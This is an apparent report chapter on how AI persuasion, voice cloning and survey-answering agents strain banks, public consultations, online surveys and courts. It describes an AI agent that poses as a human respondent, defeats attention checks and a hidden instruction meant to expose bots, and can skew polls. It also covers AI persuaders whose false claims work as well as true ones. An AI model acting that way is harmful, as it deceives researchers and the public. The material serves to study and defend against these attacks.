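### When the chatbot is persuasive

A chatbot can be persuasive while admitting that it is a machine and using true facts, so teaching people to spot fakes does not prepare them for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

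| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary people** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **The same debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

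The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. How often a partner made false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

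The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and an AI system increased it by 21p. The same skill would be useful to a fraudster, although the experiment involved only small sums and a good cause.

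Persuasion mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about political persuasion, but it doesn't help someone who has already been persuaded to send money.

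Labelling messages as AI-generated does not seem to help either. These experiments did not test labels, since participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labels have not made messages less persuasive in research so far. That is not surprising if people are responding to the facts in a message, because learning that a machine wrote it does not make the facts wrong.

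It is also unclear what advice a good warning would contain. Someone persuaded by true claims may simply be better informed. The harm comes from false claims, and from persuasion that benefits the persuader at the other person's expense. People could make it a rule never to send money during the conversation in which somebody asks for it, which would give them time to check the claims and talk to someone else. The rule is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. A messaging platform could limit how much an AI system may write, which would address the source of its advantage more directly, but a fraudster could move to another platform.

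### The liar's dividend

Warnings about fakes have another drawback, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. Once people know that software can fake a recording, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can gain support by calling true stories false, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false. These denials increased support for the politician when participants had read a report of the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen a video. The experiments predate the best video generators, so denials may now work better against video.

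In a similar case from Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, but investigations found that it was real. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most popular replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91% distrusted it and only 2% believed it. Many people pointed out that the recording contained overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet imitate.

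That argument won't hold for long, because software keeps improving at these things. Mohamed also doubts that the public was good at spotting fakes. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a cloned recording of the head of Sudan's army, General al-Burhan, and 82% of the popular replies distrusted that too. But only about 10% of the reasons people gave mentioned AI. Far more concerned the presenter's reputation and motives, and some people believed the fake recording and defended what the general appeared to say. People seem to have judged both recordings largely by whose side they were on. The replies come from people who chose to comment on X, and Mohamed inferred their beliefs from short messages, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the Sudanese public believed.

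In these cases there was some liar's dividend, but it was smaller than one might fear. It may also benefit people who are not lying on purpose, because ordinary supporters can use the possibility of fakery to reject whatever they dislike. For example, during a misinformation campaign about the supposed death of Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting the army, some people claimed that footage of him was a deepfake.

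The break-even calculation counts only attacks, so it leaves out this harm. Warning people that anything might be fake adds to the harm, because it gives them a reason to doubt every recording without explaining how to check one. Advising them to call back before sending money avoids this, because it doesn't cast doubt on recordings.

### Checking by another route

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a familiar voice as a signal of trust that criminals can now counterfeit. People can respond by listening for flaws in the fake voice, or by no longer treating a voice as enough to prove who is speaking.

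Someone who gets a suspicious call in their daughter's voice can hang up and call her saved number. To defeat this check, a scammer has to steal her phone or take over her account, and better cloning software does not help with either. A family safe word similarly tests what the caller knows rather than how they sound. These habits can outlast many generations of fakes. Training people to recognize fake voices may be out of date within a year, because it relies on flaws that the makers of voice software are working to remove.

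Calling back is also better for honest callers. People who judge by ear will turn away many real relatives, but those who call back can help after a minute's delay. Calling back improves discernment, in the sense used in the prebunking experiments, because it helps people catch fake calls without making them doubt real ones.

Any urgent demand for money should trigger a call to check, however genuine the voice sounds. The habit won't work if people wait until a caller makes them suspicious, as the Ferrari executive did.

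Scammers can adapt by discouraging victims from calling the relative. The callers in the California case claimed that a cartel was holding the daughter, which made calling her seem pointless. A scammer can also insist that the victim stay on the line. A safe word helps when the relative supposedly can't answer the phone, but families can forget it or give it away. People therefore need to know in advance that scammers commonly give a reason not to call.

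It is unclear how many families have agreed on a safe word or how many would call back under pressure, and the two numbers matter about equally. The table shows the break-even multiplier assuming people adopt the habit immediately and keep it up.

| | A tenth of targets adopt it | Half adopt it | Nine tenths adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopters follow it in 30% of attacks** | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
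| **Adopters follow it in 90% of attacks** | 1.10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |

A news story that mentions safe words probably has an effect closest to the top left of the table. A public campaign can't reach the bottom right, but a company might if it refuses to release a payment until someone has recorded a call back. The phishing trial suggests that telling staff to be careful achieves much less than such a rule.

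A researcher who publishes a test of cloned voices should say which request ought to make people stop, and what they should do next. This advice will probably protect more people than a list of telltale sounds, without revealing how to make a better clone. Prebunking videos and tips on spotting fake images are worth using for short periods, such as the weeks before an election. Labels on known fakes help somewhat but should not be the only protection.

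None of this works for a public recording. A voter who sees a video of a politician confessing can't check it by calling a known number. Voters depend on journalists, courts and officials to find out where the recording came from, and on those institutions changing their own procedures quickly enough.

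## Institutions: how long banks, agencies, surveys and courts take to adapt

A bank that stops accepting a voice as proof of identity protects all its customers, including those who have never heard of voice cloning. For many social weaknesses, this kind of change is the closest thing to a patch, because one organisation makes it and nobody else has to remember anything. Such changes are hard to time because organisations rarely announce that they have stopped doing something unsafe. The best available measure is the time between a public demonstration of a weakness and an official body's response.

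### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes preparing for a warmer world from cutting emissions. The paper argues that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper, because governments cannot supervise every small group that can train a model.

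Their main example is spear phishing, in which criminals write emails to fool a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals design files, and sells them to a foreign government that copies the weapon. Other people can step in at three points:

- **Avoid.** The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the threat of prosecution can put some criminals off.
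- **Defend.** If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and automatic warnings can make them less likely to work. The manufacturer can also limit sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- **Remedy.** If the criminal gets the files, false documents planted among them can mislead the buyer. The manufacturer's government can also make it less attractive for engineers to work for the buyer, since designs are often hard to use without their know-how.

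Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle that society has to keep repeating, in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. The manufacturer might learn that models can write convincing personal emails, respond by training its staff, and then check how many of them still fall for a test email. If training made as little difference as it did in the trial at an American healthcare organisation, the manufacturer should start the cycle again and consider limiting access to files.

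In the break-even calculation, avoidance reduces the number of attacks and defence increases the share of attacks that a fix stops. The calculation leaves out remedies because it counts attacks, not the damage each one does. This omission matters because a remedy that halved the loss from every fraud would do as much good as a defence that stopped half of all frauds.

According to Bernardi and colleagues, even when some people understand a risk, a good response can stall because too few others understand it, institutions lack the money or skills to act, or countries fail to coordinate. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades to introduce after its dangers were widely understood. Publishing a weakness can spread awareness, but it doesn't give banks or courts more staff.

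### Banks

In May 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice to the bank's voice-recognition system, without AI and after several attempts. In 2019 criminals probably used an artificial voice to defraud a British energy company, although they fooled a chief executive rather than a bank's computer. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs.

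Regulators took longer to respond. In October 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services advised the firms it regulates to avoid voice, video and text messages when verifying identity, because AI can imitate or get around them. The guidance created no new duty. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums. His remark is weak evidence of how many do, but banks have little reason to publish the checks they use.

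A bank's identity check doesn't help when a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money, so the important question is who bears the loss. The British consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about this in September 2016. Many banks joined a voluntary refund scheme in May 2019, and a binding rule followed on 7 October 2024, eight years after the complaint. The sending bank must now normally refund up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half of the refund. Customers can lose the refund if they took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent.

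Requiring banks to refund fraud victims is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, but it also encourages defence, because banks lose less if they delay suspicious payments and close the accounts that fraudsters use to collect money. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI, so it does not need updating when voice cloning improves.

It is also limited to payments within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it would not have helped the energy company, which sent its money to Hungary. American federal law generally protects consumers when someone else moves their money without permission, but not when they send it themselves. The Californian mother who wired $5,400 to the supposed kidnappers would probably have had no right to a refund.

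### Public consultations

American agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a regulation. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the plan. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency what he had done, withdrew the comments, and published his results that December.

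In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Millions came from a campaign paid for by the broadband industry. A single college student submitted millions more with simple software. Language models make such comments harder to spot, because each can have its own wording.

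In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, issued nonbinding recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It suggested that agencies consider using software to identify these comments and tell the public how they handle them.

This is less negligent than it sounds, because officials are supposed to weigh the arguments in a consultation rather than count the responses. A thousand copies of a bad argument should therefore count for no more than one. Fake comments do more harm if they invent evidence, such as a patient's account of losing treatment, or if politicians cite the totals as a measure of public opinion.

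### Online surveys

Social scientists, pollsters and AI developers rely on companies such as Prolific, which recruit and pay people to answer questionnaires. Surveys are the best documented of the four cases because researchers have measured both the threat to them and the response.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes questionnaires by itself. The agent receives an invented identity, including an age, an income and a home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It pauses for as long as a person with its assigned education level might take to read the question, then types one key at a time with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple tests that survey firms use to catch bots and careless respondents. When a question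 told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. Westwood also showed that a user could instruct it to distort the results of a poll.

The paper came out on 17 November 2025, according to Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025). Westwood published part of his method along with the warning, explaining the agent's design and putting its 500-word prompt in a supplement.

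Within days, on 21 November, Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) offered remedies, although Verasight sells surveys and had an interest in reassuring customers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood and others had overstated the danger and confused separate risks. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They submitted their reply to the journal in February 2026, and the journal rejected it in May.

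Neither side could say how many AI agents were answering surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one of the first attempts to find out, which Prolific paid for. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, and chatbots had done much better on the same questions, so the study's lead author thought old-fashioned scripted bots had probably written them. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the tool.

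The most careful test of ways to detect AI agents came eleven months after Westwood's paper. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 methods. They also tested them on 211 people who took the survey in person, to measure how often each method wrongly flags a human. Some methods were useless because people failed them too. The five best included checking for unnaturally regular typing and adding instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person can't see. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed any of the five.

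On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, a rate not clearly different from that of the verified humans. The failure rate was between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk. These figures probably overestimate the share of AI agents, because a person at home who pastes in an answer can also fail. They would be too low if more sophisticated agents went undetected.

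Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely. They asked independent experts to build agents that could beat the survey, and the tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know the tests. A seventh designer, who knew the tests fully, produced an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That cost may not protect surveys for long. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, the agent would break even in about 19 months.

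The seventh agent also shows that publishing a defence lets people prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep inventing new ones so nobody can prepare for them. But they also released their materials, which let other researchers check and reuse the tests. Prolific avoided this problem by keeping its tool private.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss a different problem, people who consult a chatbot while answering. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 712,930 survey submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026, to the ChatGPT histories of the 408 Prolific workers who made them, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers had used ChatGPT to help with only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over the period.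 Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 workers.

That is reassuring about the size of the problem, though most of the workers also used other AI services, which the histories do not cover. The response is less reassuring. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the chat history showed that the study had banned AI. Over half the assisted submissions included multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed responses, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not screen. The records end three months after Westwood's paper, so they cannot show whether researchers became stricter later in 2026.

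The profession's formal response was fairly quick. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) released a task force's report on 8 May 2026, less than six months after Westwood's paper. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) proposes a standard way for researchers to disclose how they used AI. The following month, AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) defined survey respondents as human beings. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also proposed that researchers state how many human responses an estimate is based on. These rules help only if researchers know which responses are human, which they cannot learn from a disclosure form.

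Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst results, closed permanently on 30 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) had reported in July that it had stopped taking new customers. Its trouble with bots began long before language models, and Amazon may have closed it for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Courts

In April 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama appeared to say things he had never said, to warn viewers about future fakes. In early 2020 a lawyer described a British custody case in which a mother had submitted a recording of the father making threats. She had altered it using software and online tutorials, and the lawyer's team exposed the alteration by examining the original file.

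Judges in England and Wales received guidance in December 2023 that mentioned deepfakes as a new form of forgery. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a fake video of a witness. Courts also have to deal with false claims of fakery. In 2023 lawyers for Tesla argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge did not accept that this excused Musk from answering questions about them.

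American federal courts have a low threshold for admitting a recording. The side offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice can meet that standard. The rule made sense when faking a voice was difficult, but it now relies on people being able to tell a real voice from a cloned one, which they have mostly failed to do in tests.

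A committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered a stricter test for recordings that may be AI fakes. If one side presented enough evidence that a recording was fake, the other would have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee kept this proposal in reserve, partly because courts had seen few such fakes. In August 2025 it instead put out for comment a rule on the reliability of evidence that is openly machine-generated, such as a software analysis. On the normal timetable, that rule could not take effect before December 2027. Louisiana moved faster, and since August 2025 its lawyers have had to make reasonable efforts to check that their evidence is authentic.

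Courts have some reason to wait, because a rule that made it easy to allege that a recording was fake would let wealthy litigants force their opponents to pay an expert to authenticate every genuine recording.

### The delays compared

The table gives the delay between the first prominent demonstration of a weakness and an early formal response to it. The figures are approximate because there may have been earlier demonstrations or responses.

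| | Public demonstration | Early known abuse | Formal response | Delay | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks: voice as identity** | February 2023 | March 2019 (a company, not a bank) | October 2024, New York guidance | 20 months | Advice only; some institutions reportedly still used voiceprints in July 2025 |
| **Public consultations** | December 2019 | 2017, without language models | June 2021, federal recommendations | 18 months | Agencies may ignore them |
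| **Online surveys** | November 2025 | 2024, people using chatbots | May 2026, AAPOR report | 6 months | New ethics code; good tests exist, but failure rates vary widely |
| **Courts** | April 2018 | Early 2020 | December 2023, guidance to judges in England and Wales | 68 months | A duty on lawyers in Louisiana; no federal rule on fakes by August 2025 |

Google fixed the XML flaw in Chrome three days after the report, and the earlier V8 flaw in about a month. Even the quickest institution took about six times as long as the slower of these fixes. In practice the gap is wider, because Google's patches removed the flaws, whereas most of the institutional responses only advised people to do something about the problem.

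In the break-even calculation, a fix for a social weakness takes 24 months and stops a fifth of attacks. Based on the table, 24 months seems optimistic. If guidance takes 20 months and institutions need another year to follow it, the fix arrives after 32 months, and the break-even multiplier over three years falls from 1.07 to 1.02. Surveys are more promising. If the tests that Zhang and colleagues published after 11 months stop 90% of AI agents, and half of researchers adopt them immediately, the multiplier would be about 1.45.

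In three of the four cases, people were already committing some form of the abuse before the demonstration. For example, people were flooding consultations before Weiss showed how to do it. This is mildly reassuring about publication, but the earlier abuse was cruder or used a different method, so the demonstrations may still have given a few people new ideas.

### What set the pace

Supporters of publishing often claim that it forces institutions to act, and the survey case is the best evidence for this. Within a year of Westwood's paper, several teams had measured the threat and one had published tests that anyone could use. False data directly harm survey researchers, who can add a test to their next questionnaire without asking permission. Zhang et al. and Sehgal et al. both cite Westwood's paper or the debate that followed it, so the timing is not just a coincidence. AAPOR's task force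 is weaker evidence, because its report covers AI throughout survey research and would probably have appeared anyway.

Demonstrating the attack did not make all survey platforms equally safe. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most platforms do little to check that a respondent is human. False answers harm platforms less than they harm researchers, as long as customers can't detect them. Independent tests that name the platforms, like those by Zhang and colleagues, change this by giving customers a reason to leave the platforms that do badly.

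British banks began refunding victims in response to losses rather than a demonstration of an attack. Customers lost about £460 million to this kind of fraud in 2023, nearly all of it through ordinary deception. The complaint by Which? drew attention to the problem, but a voluntary refund scheme took nearly three more years and the binding rule another five. That rule made banks liable whether or not they had read about cloned voices, so it also applied to firms that no publication would have persuaded.

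The FCC is the clearest candidate for a case where publicity changed nothing. Researchers, journalists and New York's attorney general had all raised the problem of fake comments before the FCC voted in December 2017, and it repealed net neutrality anyway. The majority had little to gain from an inquiry that would delay a decision it favoured. Voice identification is nearly another such case. The BBC's test in 2017 showed that a bank's system could mistake one person for another, and six years later Cox got past a similar system at a different bank. An institution can carry on for years if it has a plausible reply, and the banks had one. Each reporter was helping to break into an account he controlled, and a criminal would also need other personal details.

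Courts changed slowly even though judges faced no commercial pressure to ignore the problem. Their rules apply to every future case, they consult widely before making them, and one bad rule could keep genuine evidence from juries. Publishing a better way to fake recordings would probably not speed this up, because the drafting committee wanted more examples of fakes in real cases, which a laboratory demonstration doesn't provide.

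These examples can't show how often publication works, because they leave out changes that institutions made quietly. They do suggest that a demonstration leads to change fastest when the people harmed can also change the procedure. When a different group controls the procedure, it usually takes liability or a binding rule to make that group act.

### Whether AI speeds up the defence

Institutions may adapt faster than they have in the past if AI also helps them do so. Bengio and colleagues give examples from cybersecurity, where AI can find unusual activity, classify malicious software and repair old code. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025.

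AI has helped with the survey problem too. Sehgal and colleagues checked a language model's judgement against human labels for 100 submissions, then used it to sort the chat histories, which would have taken far longer by hand. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use can leave a pattern across all of a person's answers even when no single answer reveals it. Tools like these shorten two parts of the cycle, measuring a risk and comparing ways to respond to it.

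AI tools do much less to help institutions adopt a response faster. Software can draft a rule of evidence in a minute, but the committee still allowed six months for comments, and the rule would then have had to pass through several more bodies. A bank can use AI to find every procedure that relies on a voice and still take years to replace its telephone system. In most of the four cases, the institution knew what it could do long before it acted, so faster analysis would not have shortened the delay much.

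The same tools also help attackers. Only one agent beat Zhang and colleagues' tests, and its designer used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and kept refining the agent against the survey. Bengio and colleagues say the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, and cite one study that finds attackers ahead in biology, where AI may increase their lead.

Bengio and colleagues also describe current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against AI, and a measure that suits one country may not suit another with a different language or less money. Most of these measures still lack the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues ran with verified humans. Without that test, a survey firm might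 have adopted one of the checks that ordinary people fail.

One weak institution can also undo the work of another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a bank that calls customers back before releasing money depends on telephone companies to stop criminals from taking over the customers' numbers.

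A shortage of money also limits adaptation. The British government's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, which could narrow the gap, depending on how much of it goes to resilience and how soon. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the fact that whoever pays for protection gets only some of the benefit, as with the chemical plants.
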